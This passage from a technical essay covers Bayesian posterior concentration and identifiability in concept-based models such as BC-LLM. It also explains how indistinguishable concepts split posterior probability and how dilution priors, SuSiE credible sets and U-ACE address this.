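When the analyst has to average over unknown coefficients, how fast the posterior narrows depends on what is wrong with the rival set. *Concentration of posterior probabilities and normalized L0 criteria in regression* (Rossell, 2018) compares the best set of variables with two kinds of rival. If the rival lacks a needed variable, its probability falls exponentially with $n$, at a rate set by how much further it diverges from the truth than the best set does. If the rival contains every needed variable plus some extras, only the Occam factor penalises it, and its probability falls more slowly. Under standard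 priors, each extra variable multiplies that probability by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

In the earlier pet example, 200 patients gave odds of only 5.7 to 1 against the needless concept. If the proportions stayed the same, reaching odds of 99 to 1 would take about 62,000 patients.

An analyst can make the posterior narrow faster with a prior that strongly favours small sets, or with a very wide prior for the coefficients. Rossell warns that both also penalise concepts that belong in the set. In his simulations with 5, 10 or 20 relevant variables, the priors best at discarding irrelevant variables missed substantially more of the relevant ones. He recommends milder priors unless there is a lot of data or the effects are strong.

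Under some priors, a relevant concept's inclusion probability stays low however much data the analyst collects. Narisetty and He examine spike-and-slab priors in which the spike is a narrow normal distribution of fixed width instead of an exact zero. Suppose that a concept's true coefficient equals the standard deviation of the spike, that the slab is ten times as wide, and that the prior chance of inclusion is 50%. In their simplest setting, with uncorrelated variables, the inclusion probability then settles at about 14%. More data make the estimate of the coefficient more precise, but a coefficient of that size is still more likely under the spike, which represents negligible effects, than under the slab. Narisetty and He solve the problem by making the spike narrower as the sample grows.

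When the posterior concentrates on the best set, it also limits how often a different set ranks first. Rossell proves that the chance of this happening is at most twice the average posterior probability of all the other sets combined. If the best set receives 99% of the probability on average across datasets, another set ranks first in at most 2% of them.

### Theorem 3.1

Feng and colleagues prove that with enough data BC-LLM settles on the concept sets that predict best, even if its language model proposes concepts with the wrong probabilities. They score a concept set $\vec{c}$ by the average log probability that it gives to an outcome when its coefficients are as good as possible:

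$$L(\vec{c}) = \max_{\vec\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(Y \mid X, \vec\theta, \vec{c})\big]$$

The average is over the whole population of patients, not just the sample. $\mathcal{C}^*$ is the collection of all concept sets with the highest score, and $\Pi_n$ is the collection of stationary distributions that the sampler has when it runs on $n$ observations. Theorem 3.1 states that if the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the coefficients have a Gaussian prior and certain regularity conditions hold, then

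$$\inf\{\pi(\mathcal{C}^*) : \pi \in \Pi_n\} \to 1 \quad \text{in probability as } n \to \infty$$

The infimum is taken over stationary distributions because a sampler with inconsistent proposals may have several, for example when it never reaches some sets from others. The theorem guarantees that each of them puts nearly all its probability on $\mathcal{C}^*$, but not that they equal the Bayesian posterior at any finite $n$.

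$L$ measures only prediction, so the sets in $\mathcal{C}^*$ are those whose predictions diverge least on average from the true chances of readmission. None of them has to be exactly right, although Feng and colleagues describe the result as convergence to the true concepts. Ordinary Bayesian inference behaves the same way. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) cites a 1966 result by Robert Berk that the posterior eventually concentrates on the set of closest models. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends this to infinite collections of candidates, where the speed of concentration depends on how rich the collection is and how much prior probability lies near the closest candidates. The posterior can therefore narrow onto a wrong explanation if every candidate is wrong.

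$\mathcal{C}^*$ can also have many members. If two different concept sets predict equally well, the formula implies that their combined probability approaches 1 but does not determine how that probability is divided between them.

The proof in the appendix covers fewer cases than the formula suggests, because it assumes there are no such ties. Ignoring the order of concepts, one set must score higher than every other by at least some gap $\Delta$. The probability outside $\mathcal{C}^*$ then falls exponentially at a rate that depends on $\Delta$, which has the same role as the average divergence in the calculation above. The proof also excludes sets in which two concepts have identical values on every input.

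The remaining conditions mostly concern the language model. The number of different concepts it might ever propose may grow with the data, but the logarithm of that number must grow more slowly than $n$, since otherwise other concepts could by chance fit the data about as well as the best ones. Also, whichever concepts the sampler currently keeps, the best one to add must belong to the best set, and the language model must propose it with at least some fixed probability. Even with a good language model, the best addition can fall outside the best set. For example, if the best set contains smoking, alcohol and drugs and the current set contains none of them, the best single addition may be the broader concept of substance use.

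### Five planted concepts

Feng and colleagues tested how much data is enough in an experiment where they knew the right answer. They took the complaint and social-history sections of about 7,000 real hospital notes and generated an artificial outcome from five concepts. Unemployment, retirement and alcohol each added 4 to the log odds of the outcome, recreational drugs added 5, and smoking subtracted 4. These effects are very strong, comparable to the example with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, where the concept shifts the log odds by 4.4. They did not tell the language model, GPT-4o-mini, what the outcome meant, so it could not guess the concepts from medical knowledge.

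Feng and colleagues used BC-LLM to search for six concepts in 100, 200, 400 or 800 training notes, then tested its predictions on 500 others. They repeated this with four random selections of notes. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as an "oracle" model that received the five true concepts and only had to estimate their coefficients. It also recovered more of the true concepts than two simpler methods, and its predictive advantage over them grew with the number of notes. One of those methods has a language model summarise the predictive keyphrases once. The other repeatedly adds a concept after giving the language model a few misclassified notes, but can't revise its earlier choices.

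As the number of notes grew from 100 to 800, the posterior narrowed visibly towards the five planted concepts. Even unlimited data would not determine the sixth concept, because every set that contains the five true concepts and one irrelevant one has the same score $L$. The experiment therefore does not meet the proof's condition that there is a single best set.

The measure of recovery was also lenient. A learned concept counted as correct if its values had an absolute correlation above 0.5 with those of a true concept. In the invented table of 100 notes, smoking and alcohol have a correlation of 0.83, so this rule would accept either in place of the other. Feng and colleagues checked the matches by hand and found all the pairs closely related. But "currently smokes" counts as a match for "smoked in the present or the past", so a match can leave the choice between such versions of the smoking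 concept unresolved.

### Three kinds of bunting

The second experiment used photographs of birds. Nobody knows the best concept set for this task, but some concepts, such as the background or how the bird is sitting, are clearly irrelevant to its species. Feng and colleagues report results for seven groups of similar birds, with about 30 training images per class. They replaced the birds' names with meaningless labels so the language model could not rely on prior knowledge of each species.

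For the buntings, small birds divided into three classes, BC-LLM learned sets of four concepts. Concepts about backgrounds and the bird's position had a noticeable share of the posterior with a third of the training images, about ten per class, and a smaller share with all of them. The one-summary method still chose "sitting sideways", "on a perch" and "feeding or foraging" even with all the images.

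The calculation predicts that more data will weaken coincidental associations. Among ten photographs of a species, several may happen to show the bird on a perch, but the pattern fades as more photographs are added. More data would not rule out a background that goes with the species throughout the collection, as when people photograph one kind of bunting mostly at garden feeders. That background predicts the label, so it could belong to the best-predicting set of concepts.

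Feng and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, which for two classes is the probability that the model scores a random member of the class higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. For the buntings, BC-LLM scored 0.932, a pretrained image network with a newly trained last layer scored 0.919, and the two simpler methods scored 0.629 and 0.681. BC-LLM matched or exceeded the network on six of the seven groups and was slightly behind on sparrows, the group with the most classes. Most of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty, and the 95% intervals overlap for every group except terns (0.817 against 0.714).

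The bunting models were also tested on images that contained no bunting. When shown a dog in a rainbow unicorn costume, both simpler methods were more than 95% confident that it was the most colourful bunting. BC-LLM, which averages the predictions of its sampled concept sets, was less certain. It was also the least certain on average across 30 photographs of finches.

### Readmission after heart failure

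For the third study, Feng and colleagues worked with the data science team at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital. The hospital's existing model used laboratory values and similar records to predict which heart-failure patients would return unexpectedly within 30 days. BC-LLM kept that model's risk score as one input and searched the discharge summaries of 1,000 patients for four concepts to add. On 500 other patients, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.64. The interval around the new figure runs from 0.58 to 0.70, which includes the old one. Because both models were tested on the same patients, a direct test of the difference would be more informative than checking whether the interval includes the old figure.

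Neither model separates the two groups of patients well, and weak effects leave the posterior wide. Suppose a concept raises the chance of readmission from 15% to 25%, and a rival concept disagrees with it on 8% of notes. The expected log odds would then reach 99 to 1 only after about 1,800 patients, nearly twice as many as the study had.

The posterior shares that Feng and colleagues report for individual concepts are also coarse. They are all multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests that they come from about 17 sampled concept sets. Even if those samples were independent, a reported share of 50% would have a standard error of 12 percentage points. A difference smaller than that between two concepts' shares is weak evidence for ranking one above the other.

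Four clinicians rated about 25 features and concepts from 1 to 3 for relevance to readmission, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. Three of the four belonged to the hospital's data science team, and one of those three was a co-author. The clinicians found BC-LLM's model substantially more interpretable and meaningful than the existing one. They said many of its concepts were known causes of readmission, and they valued those that a hospital can act on, such as poorly controlled diabetes or a drug regimen that is hard to follow. Substance dependence was a useful addition because the hospital's structured records seldom include it.

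These ratings measure whether a concept is medically plausible, not whether the data support it over the alternatives. A language model trained on medical texts will tend to propose concepts that clinicians recognise, even when data from 1,000 patients are not enough to choose between them.

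## Why correlated and indistinguishable concepts stay unresolved

Data from more patients would settle some of the hospital's choices between concepts, such as smoking and alcohol, but would not help with others. If "does the patient smoke?" and "is the patient a smoker?" have the same answer for everyone, no amount of patient data can distinguish between the two questions.

### Observational equivalence and identifiability

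Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, call two settings of a model's unknown quantities observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to every possible observation. In a concept model the unknowns are the concept set $c$ and its coefficients $\theta$. Two explanations are therefore equivalent when

$$P(y \mid x, c, \theta) = P(y \mid x, c', \theta')$$

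for both outcomes $y$ and for every input $x$ that can turn up in the data.

Explanations can be sorted into groups whose members all make the same predictions. A feature of an explanation is identifiable if it never differs between members of the same group. For example, if a model predicts hospital readmission from clinical notes, the chance of readmission for a given note is always identifiable, because equivalent explanations agree on it by definition. The name of the concept that explains that chance may not be. The model as a whole is identifiable only if each group has a single member. Identifiability depends on the kind of observations, not on how many there are.

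For two concepts that always have the same value, a short calculation shows what happens to the posterior. The ratio of their marginal likelihoods, known as the Bayes factor, is

$$\frac{p(y \mid c_1, X)}{p(y \mid c_2, X)} = \frac{\int \prod_i p(y_i \mid \phi_1(x_i), \theta)\; p(\theta \mid c_1)\, d\theta}{\int \prod_i p(y_i \mid \phi_2(x_i), \theta)\; p(\theta \mid c_2)\, d\theta}$$

Since $\phi_1(x_i) = \phi_2(x_i)$ for every note, the two products are equal for every $\theta$. If the coefficient priors also match, the integrals are equal and the Bayes factor is 1. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds at every sample size. An analyst who starts at 60% for one concept and 40% for the other will have the same probabilities after ten million notes.

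### Four ways for concepts to look alike

Rewordings are the simplest case. If a concept is a function from notes to answers, two questions that always have the same answer are the same concept, so data cannot favour either wording. In practice, a language model may answer the two questions differently on a few notes. The data can then favour one wording, but only because the model's answers to it predict the outcome better.

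A negation is equivalent too, with different coefficients. If $\phi_2 = 1 - \phi_1$, then

$$\theta_0 + \theta_1\phi_1 = (\theta_0 + \theta_1) - \theta_1\phi_2$$

so "does the note leave out smoking?" can make the same predictions as "does the note mention smoking?". If the chance of readmission is 30% with smoking and 10% without it, the intercept and coefficient are −2.20 and 1.35 for the positive question and −0.85 and −1.35 for the negative one. The coefficient priors match only if the analyst transforms them in the same way. Analysts usually centre the prior for the intercept on zero, which gives a permanent advantage to the question whose intercept is closer to zero. If that prior has a standard deviation of 2, the advantage approaches 1.7 to 1 as data accumulate. With a standard deviation of 10 it is negligible.

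Concepts with different meanings can also coincide. The philosopher W. V. Quine's example was "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys", which may apply to exactly the same animals. A biologist who records only ordinary animals will never learn whether a trait depends on the heart or the kidneys, though a single unusual animal with a heart and no kidneys could help. The hospital would have the same problem if its doctors added a "lifestyle" heading only to the notes of patients who smoke. Notes from a clinic that puts the heading in every record would separate the heading from the smoking, but more notes from these doctors would not.

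The remedy is easier when the question is about a network. An analyst can write a note that has the heading but no smoking, give it to the network and read the output. This doesn't work for finding out what predicts readmission, because an invented patient has no outcome.

Smoking and alcohol are strongly correlated but differ on 8 of the 100 invented notes, so the choice between them is identifiable. More notes will settle it, although this can take thousands when disagreements are rare or effects are weak. The disagreements also have to be real rather than labelling errors. If two concepts truly differ on one note in 1,000 and a language model mislabels each of them on about 1% of notes, about 20 notes in 1,000 will show a disagreement, nearly all of them because of labelling errors. If the error rates were 0.9% for one concept and 1.1% for the other, that small difference would outweigh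 the real disagreements.

Finally, a combination of concepts can determine another concept even if no two of them are alike. If every patient is either employed, unemployed or retired, any two of these concepts determine the third, so with suitable coefficients all three pairs make the same predictions. If 50% of patients are employed, 15% unemployed and 35% retired, the correlation between unemployment and retirement is only −0.31, and a search for highly correlated pairs would miss the problem. More notes can show whether work status matters and whether one of the three concepts is enough alone. But if all three groups have different readmission rates, no amount of notes will show which pair is right.

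A similar tie could arise in the experiment with five planted concepts, where Feng and colleagues gave unemployment and retirement equal effects. If no note implies that a patient is both unemployed and retired, a single question, whether the patient is unemployed or retired, could replace both planted concepts without changing any prediction.

### What the prior decides

In many problems the data can only narrow the answer down to a region. Econometricians call such models partially identified. For example, a hospital that records ages in completed years may want its patients' exact average age. If the recorded ages average 70, the exact average is between 70 and 71. Data from more patients make the recorded average more precise but don't show where in that range the exact average lies.

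Jiang (2018), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, discusses rounded data of this kind and proves a general result about large samples. In the simplest case, the posterior approaches the prior restricted to the values that the data allow. If the prior for the exact average was flat, the probability that the average is above 70.5 will be 50% even with a million patients.

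With concepts, the region is a group of equivalent explanations. If the coefficient priors match, the posterior of a concept set $c$ in the group $G$ is

$$P(c \mid D) = P(G \mid D)\; \times\; P(c \mid G)$$

The data determine the first factor but never change the second, which is the share of the group's prior probability that belonged to $c$. Florens and Simoni state the general rule that, once the identifiable part is known, the posterior of the rest equals its prior.

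A concept's probability can therefore rise even when no evidence favours it over its equivalents. If two wordings of the smoking question start at 25% each and alcohol starts at 50%, strong evidence for smoking will raise each wording to nearly 50%. Both probabilities have nearly doubled, but the odds between the two wordings are still even.

Data can change the odds between concepts in a group if the prior links each concept to the size of its effect. Florens and Simoni point out that data can be informative about an unidentified quantity when the prior makes it depend on an identified one. Suppose smoking and the lifestyle heading always coincide, and the analyst expects a heading to have a smaller effect, so the prior for the coefficient has a standard deviation of 1 for the heading and 2 for smoking. If the true coefficient is 3, the Bayes factor levels off at about 15 to 1 in favour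 of smoking as data accumulate. This is reasonable if the two priors express medical knowledge, but if they are accidental software settings, the analyst may mistake their effect for evidence.

A preference for simple explanations can do more harm in partially identified problems than elsewhere. *On Bayesian Oracle Properties* (Jiang and Li, 2015) considers a quantity for which each observation gives only a lower and an upper bound. The lower bounds average −0.1, the upper bounds average 0.3, and the true mean is 0.1. A model that fixes the mean at 0 is compatible with the bounds and simpler than its rivals, so a prior that penalises complexity can give this wrong model nearly all the probability. The broad question about being out of work could displace the two planted concepts in the same way.

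Jiang and Li advise against such a penalty when several models fit equally well. They treat all the best-fitting models together as the true model, and consider averaging over models more reliable than selecting one, because the selected model may exclude the truth.

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, Tamer and Walker (2026) reduce the influence of the prior by estimating the region of parameter values compatible with the outcome probabilities. They first infer the probability of each outcome given the inputs, which data can determine, and then calculate the region from those probabilities. They prove that, under certain conditions, the posterior for this region converges to the true region. For the hospital, the equivalent would be to report that the relevant concept is either smoking or the lifestyle heading, without giving a probability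 for each. That answer is less specific, but more data can confirm or refute it.

### Too little data, or the wrong kind

When two concepts each have a posterior of 50%, collecting more notes may help separate them or may be useless. Suppose one hospital compares smoking with alcohol on 200 notes. The concepts disagree on four notes, and two of those outcomes match smoking while the other two match alcohol. Under the earlier assumption that the chances are 0.9 and 0.1, the Bayes factor is exactly 1. Another hospital compares smoking with a heading that always accompanies it, and also gets a Bayes factor of 1. Only the first hospital should collect more notes of the same kind, because its two concepts sometimes disagree.

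Trying a different prior doesn't reveal the difference. Prior odds of 3 to 1 would give a posterior of 75% in both hospitals.

The analyst can check whether two sets of concepts are equivalent from the concept values alone, without knowing any outcomes. For two single concepts, counting the notes on which their values differ is enough. For larger sets, the analyst can try to write each concept in one set as a constant plus a weighted sum of the concepts in the other. If every concept in both sets can be written exactly this way, the sets are equivalent on those notes. This check would catch the problem with employed, unemployed and retired patients that pairwise correlations miss.

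Two concepts that agree throughout a sample may still disagree elsewhere. If they agree in all of 1,000 randomly chosen notes, the analyst can be 95% confident only that they disagree in fewer than about 0.3% of notes overall. Knowing where the concepts' values come from can settle whether they could ever disagree. Two rewordings agree because they mean the same thing, but the lifestyle heading accompanies smoking because of a habit that the doctors could change.

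When the concepts disagree on some notes, the analyst can use the expected log odds to estimate whether enough of those notes will ever arrive. If ten years of notes would add only 0.1 nats, the hospital will not resolve the choice in practice, even though it is identifiable in theory.

Simulation is a more general check that works even when the formulas are too complicated. The analyst takes real notes, generates artificial outcomes from one candidate explanation and runs the whole analysis on samples of increasing size. If that explanation gets a high posterior probability with 20,000 notes but not with 1,000, the problem was a lack of data. If the odds stay at their starting value at every size, the explanations are equivalent on those notes. The larger samples must include different notes, because copying the same 1,000 adds no new combinations of concepts.

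### BC-LLM's smoking variants

In the experiment with planted concepts, the posterior from BC-LLM contained many versions of the smoking question. Feng and colleagues describe these as essentially impossible to distinguish and call the result "both expected and desired". They are right about true rewordings, because no data could justify confidence in a single wording.

Feng and colleagues count two concepts as matching when their absolute correlation is above 0.5, so matches can include opposites and closely overlapping concepts as well as rewordings of the same question. Opposites are equivalent to the original question. Current smoking and a history of smoking overlap closely, but they differ for patients who have quit, so enough data can separate them.

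The threshold also allows concepts to disagree on many notes. If two concepts are each present in 40% of notes and their correlation is 0.5, they differ on 24% of the notes. With an effect as strong as in the 0.9 and 0.1 example, a few dozen notes would usually be enough to tell such a pair apart. Several smoking concepts in a posterior may therefore be harmless rewordings or real alternatives that the sampler has not yet resolved. An analyst can find out by counting the notes on which the concepts' labels differ.

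### How rewordings split the probability

Rewordings may be harmless individually, but together they distort the probabilities that analysts usually report. Imagine a list with four wordings of the smoking question and one question about alcohol, of which exactly one is the right concept. Each has a prior probability of 0.2, and the data favour each smoking question over alcohol by a Bayes factor of 81. The posterior probability of each smoking question is

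$$\frac{81}{4 \times 81 + 1} = 0.249$$

The probability that the concept is one of the four wordings of smoking is 0.997, but each wording has a probability below 0.25. Keeping only concepts with an inclusion probability above 0.5 would exclude all four wordings and alcohol, leaving an empty set.

This rule selects the set that statisticians call the median probability model. In *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018) study it in regressions with several copies of one variable. They allow a set to contain more than one copy and use the g-prior, a coefficient prior that accounts for correlations between variables. With that prior, the number of copies in a set doesn't affect its marginal likelihood. The rule then selects either all the copies or none, and it can select none even if at least one probably belongs in the model.

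Suppose a group contains four copies of a concept, each with a 50% prior chance of inclusion. The 15 possible combinations with at least one copy are equally probable, and each copy appears in eight of them, so its inclusion probability is 8/15 of the group's. If there is a 90% chance that the group belongs in the model, each copy has a probability of only 0.48, and the rule drops all four.

Barbieri and colleagues conclude that correlation may make the median model's predictions slightly worse, though it harms the single most probable model's predictions more. Correlation harms an explanation more than it harms predictions, because the explanation then omits a property that very probably matters.

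A common coefficient prior also gives different marginal likelihoods to sets of concepts that can make identical predictions. If every coefficient has an independent normal prior with variance 1, the total effect of $j$ copies of a concept has variance $j$, so a set's marginal likelihood depends on how many copies it contains.

Barbieri and colleagues find that the better guide is the joint probability that at least one copy belongs:

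$$P(G \text{ is represented} \mid y, X) = \sum_{c\,:\,c\, \cap\, G \neq \varnothing} p(c \mid y, X)$$

With a sampler such as BC-LLM, this group inclusion probability is approximately the share of sampled sets that contain at least one member of the group. Adding the individual probabilities gives the same number only if no set contains two members. In the readmission study, "history of drug use" appeared in 76% of the sampled sets and "substance dependence" in 6%. The probability that at least one of them belongs is between 76% and 82%, depending on how often they appeared together.

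The analyst has to decide which concepts form a group. It is safer to do this before looking at the posterior, because almost any group will reach a high probability if it is broad enough.

### Dilution priors

Group probabilities solve the reporting problem, but the prior still favours groups with more questions on the list. In the example with five questions, smoking began with a probability of 0.8 and alcohol with 0.2 only because four of the questions were about smoking. Even if the data had favoured alcohol by 3 to 1 over each smoking question, smoking would have come out ahead, at 57% to 43%.

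George (2010), in *Dilution Priors*, describes an extreme case in which one of ten variables is distinctive and the other nine are nearly identical to each other. If every set of variables is equally probable, the set containing only the distinctive variable has a prior probability of 1/1,024. Adding more near-copies of the other nine pushes this towards zero, even if the distinctive variable is the only one that matters. George argues that the nine near-copies should count as one variable, which would give that set a prior probability of 1/4. A dilution prior does this by dividing a fixed amount of probability among similar sets.

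In the smoking example, a dilution prior gives each property a probability of one half and divides smoking's half among the four wordings.

| | Equal prior for each question | Posterior | Equal prior for each property | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each smoking question** | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.125 | 0.247 |
| **Smoking in any wording** | 0.800 | 0.997 | 0.500 | 0.988 |
| **Alcohol** | 0.200 | 0.003 | 0.500 | 0.012 |

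The dilution prior corrects the odds between smoking and alcohol from 324:1 to 81:1. It doesn't raise the probability of any single wording, so the analyst still has to report the group.

George proposes three ways to construct such priors. One generates random artificial outcomes and gives each set a prior probability equal to the share of outcomes that it fits better than any other set does. Near-copies fit similar outcomes, so they split that share between them. This method takes a lot of computation because it has to consider every possible set.

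Another approach multiplies a set's prior probability by a measure of how little its variables overlap, such as the determinant of their correlation matrix. The determinant is 1 for uncorrelated variables and 0 if two are identical. It takes little computation but penalises only overlap within a set. In the smoking example each set contains one question, so the determinant is always 1 and the prior doesn't change.

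The remaining construction makes a set's prior probability proportional to the sum of its distances from all the other sets. For the five questions, this gives exactly the diluted prior in the table, because alcohol is far from four questions and each smoking question is far from only one. The match isn't exact in general. If there were a second alternative to smoking, equally far from every other question, the smoking questions would together get 44% instead of a third.

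*Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (Ma, 2018) suggests a simpler method that first groups variables whose absolute correlations are above a threshold such as 0.9. Whenever the model adds a variable, each available group has the same prior chance of supplying it, and the members of a group share that chance equally. The result depends on the threshold. Smoking and alcohol have a correlation of 0.83 in the invented table, so they would be in separate groups at 0.9 and in the same group at 0.8.

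Every dilution prior also has the drawback that the odds between two concepts depend on what else is on the list. The odds between the original smoking question and alcohol are 81 to 1 when the list contains only those two, but about 20 to 1 after three rewordings of the smoking question are added. George therefore considers dilution priors inappropriate for comparing two particular models, and recommends them for averaging or searching over many.

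BC-LLM has no complete list of concepts from which to calculate overlaps or distances. George notes that some priors dilute automatically, such as one for decision trees that first chooses a variable and then where to split it. A language model's prior would also dilute automatically if its probabilities amounted to choosing a property first and then a wording, but BC-LLM doesn't guarantee that they do.

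### Credible sets from genetics

Geneticists face a version of this problem when they try to find which genetic variants affect a trait, because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression*, report that typical studies contain many pairs of variants with correlations above 0.99, and some with a correlation of 1. Their method, SuSiE ("sum of single effects"), finds groups of indistinguishable variables without the analyst having to define the groups first.

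Suppose there are four candidate variables, two wordings of a smoking question and two of an unemployment question. Smoking and unemployment both matter, and the two wordings of each question always agree. The posterior gives 0.25 to each of the four pairs that combine a smoking question with an unemployment question, so every question has an inclusion probability of 0.5. Inclusion probabilities don't show which concepts occur together, so those four numbers leave out the established result that one smoking question and one unemployment question belong in the model.

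Other common methods don't convey this either. The lasso selects one combination without indicating that others fit equally well. The elastic net selects all four variables. Methods that limit the share of false discoveries select none, because no individual variable is certain enough.

SuSiE writes the coefficients as a sum of $L$ separate effects, each of which belongs to exactly one variable:

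$$\theta = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \theta^{(l)}, \qquad \text{each } \theta^{(l)} \text{ with one non-zero entry}$$

For a single effect, the calculation is the one that the hospital used for its five questions. With a prior probability $\pi_j$ for each variable and a Bayes factor $B_j$ that compares a model containing only that variable with an empty one, the probability that the effect belongs to variable $j$ is

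$$\alpha_j = \frac{\pi_j B_j}{\sum_k \pi_k B_k}$$

The method then adds variables to a credible set in decreasing order of $\alpha_j$ until their total probability reaches 95%. In the smoking example, the running totals are 0.249, 0.498, 0.748 and 0.997, so the 95% credible set contains the four smoking questions and leaves out alcohol. With several effects, the algorithm estimates one while holding the others at their current estimates, moves to the next, and repeats the cycle until the estimates stop changing. This gives a credible set for each effect that the data support.

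*Prescreen, Then Subsample* (2026) notes that the probabilities depend on an approximation. The analyst also has to choose an upper limit $L$ on the number of effects. The type of approximation matters a great deal when variables are very highly correlated. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022) use a different one in *A Flexible Empirical Bayes Approach to Multiple Linear Regression*, and it gives a noticeable coefficient to only one of the correlated variables. They say that this has little effect on predictions but limits what an analyst can conclude about the selected variables. For the smoking questions, this approximation could give near certainty to one arbitrary wording.

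Wang and colleagues developed SuSiE for linear regression, but concept models usually predict yes-or-no outcomes. *Bayesian variable selection in a Cox proportional hazards model* (2025) extends the method to time-to-event data, using approximate posteriors for each effect. Logistic concept models need a similar extension.

Geneticists also have to clean up the output. If the algorithm looks for more effects than there are, the probabilities for a superfluous effect are spread over nearly all the variables, so its credible set contains nearly all of them. Analysts therefore discard sets whose members are too weakly correlated. *Variant selection to maximize variance explained in cis-Mendelian randomization* requires every pair in a set to have an absolute correlation of at least 0.5. *Proteogenomic links to human metabolic diseases* found that SuSiE sometimes reported overlapping sets. It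 therefore tried limits of 2 to 10 on the number of effects and kept the highest at which variants in the credible sets were no longer correlated with each other. *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming* (2022) applies an optimisation step to SuSiE's probabilities and argues that the combination can detect many more effects than SuSiE alone.

Separate credible sets can't describe every kind of tie. If every pair of the variables employed, unemployed and retired explains the data equally well, the right summary is "two of these three", which doesn't divide into one set for each effect. A variable's absence from every credible set is weak evidence that it has no effect. Wang and colleagues compare it to a non-significant test result, which doesn't show that there is no effect.

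A credible set doesn't distinguish equivalent variables from variables that the data have not yet separated. With little data, a 95% set might contain four questions about smoking and one about alcohol. More notes could remove the alcohol question and separate current smoking from past smoking, but they would never reduce a group of true rewordings to one question. The analyst can tell the two kinds of variable apart by comparing their values note by note.

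## Estimating which concepts an already trained network uses

An analyst can test a trained network on invented notes, but many explanation methods rely only on patterns in its outputs on ordinary inputs.

### Concept activations with error bars

Piratla and colleagues developed one such method, U-ACE (uncertainty-aware concept explanations), for image classifiers. The analyst has to name the concepts but does not have to label the images in the probe dataset. A separate model, CLIP, supplies the concept scores. It turns images and phrases into vectors, and the vectors of an image and a phrase that describes it point in similar directions.

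For image $x$ and concept $k$, let $\theta_k$ be the angle between the two vectors. The closer $\cos\theta_k$ is to 1, the better the phrase fits the image. These cosines are CLIP's scores, and the classifier may encode the concept poorly or not at all. U-ACE therefore finds the weighted sum of the classifier's last-layer activations that best reproduces CLIP's scores across the probe dataset. A second angle, $\alpha_k$, measures the remaining mismatch; $\cos\alpha_k$ is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 if the classifier encodes nothing similar.

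The concept's activation in the classifier should then lie between $\cos(\theta_k+\alpha_k)$ and $\cos(\theta_k-\alpha_k)$. The midpoint of that range and its half-width are

$$m_k(x) = \cos\theta_k\cos\alpha_k, \qquad s_k(x) = \sin\theta_k\sin\alpha_k$$

For example, when $\cos\theta_k = 0.3$, the activation is 0.27 ± 0.42 if the classifier encodes the concept well ($\cos\alpha_k = 0.9$) and 0.06 ± 0.93 if it encodes the concept badly ($\cos\alpha_k = 0.2$).

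U-ACE then fits a linear regression that predicts the classifier's logit for a class from the activations. The weight $w_k$ is the concept's importance. Errors in the activations should not change the prediction much, so concepts with wide error bars should have small weights. The prior expresses this preference:

$$w_k \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\; \frac{\lambda}{\epsilon_k^2}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon_k$ is the average of $s_k(x)$ over the probe dataset, and $\lambda$ sets the overall width. In the example, the badly encoded concept's prior variance is about a fifth of the other's. Because everything is linear and Gaussian, the posterior over all the weights is a normal distribution with an exact formula:

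$$\Sigma^{-1} = \beta\, C C^{\top} + \lambda^{-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\epsilon_1^2, \dots, \epsilon_K^2), \qquad \mu = \beta\,\Sigma\, C\, Y$$

$C$ holds the activations, with one column per image, $Y$ holds the logits, and $1/\beta$ is the variance of the part of the logit that the concepts don't explain. The first term of $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the information from the probe dataset, and the second is that from the prior. U-ACE ranks concepts by their posterior mean divided by their posterior standard deviation.

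The classifier's outputs contain no random noise, so $1/\beta$ could in principle be close to zero, but Piratla and colleagues got better explanations by tuning both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ to the data. The width of the posterior therefore depends partly on that tuning. The regression also can't distinguish use from correlation, so it can give some weight to a concept that the classifier encodes but doesn't use if that concept accompanies one the classifier does use.

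### Irrelevant concepts

An analyst who doesn't know which concepts a classifier uses will start with a long list of candidates, most of them irrelevant. Suppose one concept is exactly what the classifier computes and has a weight of 1, while noise gives each irrelevant concept an estimated weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Each irrelevant concept's estimated weight is below 1 with probability 97.7%. The probability that the right concept ranks first is then 79% with 10 irrelevant concepts, 32% with 50 and 10% with 100.

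Piratla and colleagues prove that ordinary regression has this exponential decline, and that in the same setting U-ACE gives the right concept a weight of 1 and every other concept 0. The comparison gives U-ACE an advantage, because they use one noisy estimate of each concept's direction in the network for ordinary regression but the exact average direction for U-ACE. With the exact average, an irrelevant concept would get a weight of 0 even without the special prior.

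Their experiments are better evidence. They trained a small network to distinguish cars from planes in photographs with a letter pasted in the corner, and explained it with twelve relevant concepts. They then added animal names to the list. U-ACE still ranked the relevant concepts highly with 50 animals added, while O-CBM and Y-CBM, two other regression methods that use CLIP without error bars, got steadily worse as the list grew.

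A larger test used a network that recognises scenes such as coasts and runways, with 730 candidate concepts and 50 scene types. As a reference, Piratla and colleagues used a regression on concept labels that people had assigned to the images. They converted each method's scores to ranks between 0 and 1 and measured the average distance from the reference for its top 20 concepts. They did this with two image collections, ADE20K and PASCAL, and measured how much each method's ranks changed between them. They also tested TCAV, an older method that learns each concept from labelled examples.

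| | Distance from reference, ADE20K | Distance from reference, PASCAL | Change between collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TCAV** | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| **O-CBM** | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| **Y-CBM** | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| **U-ACE** | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

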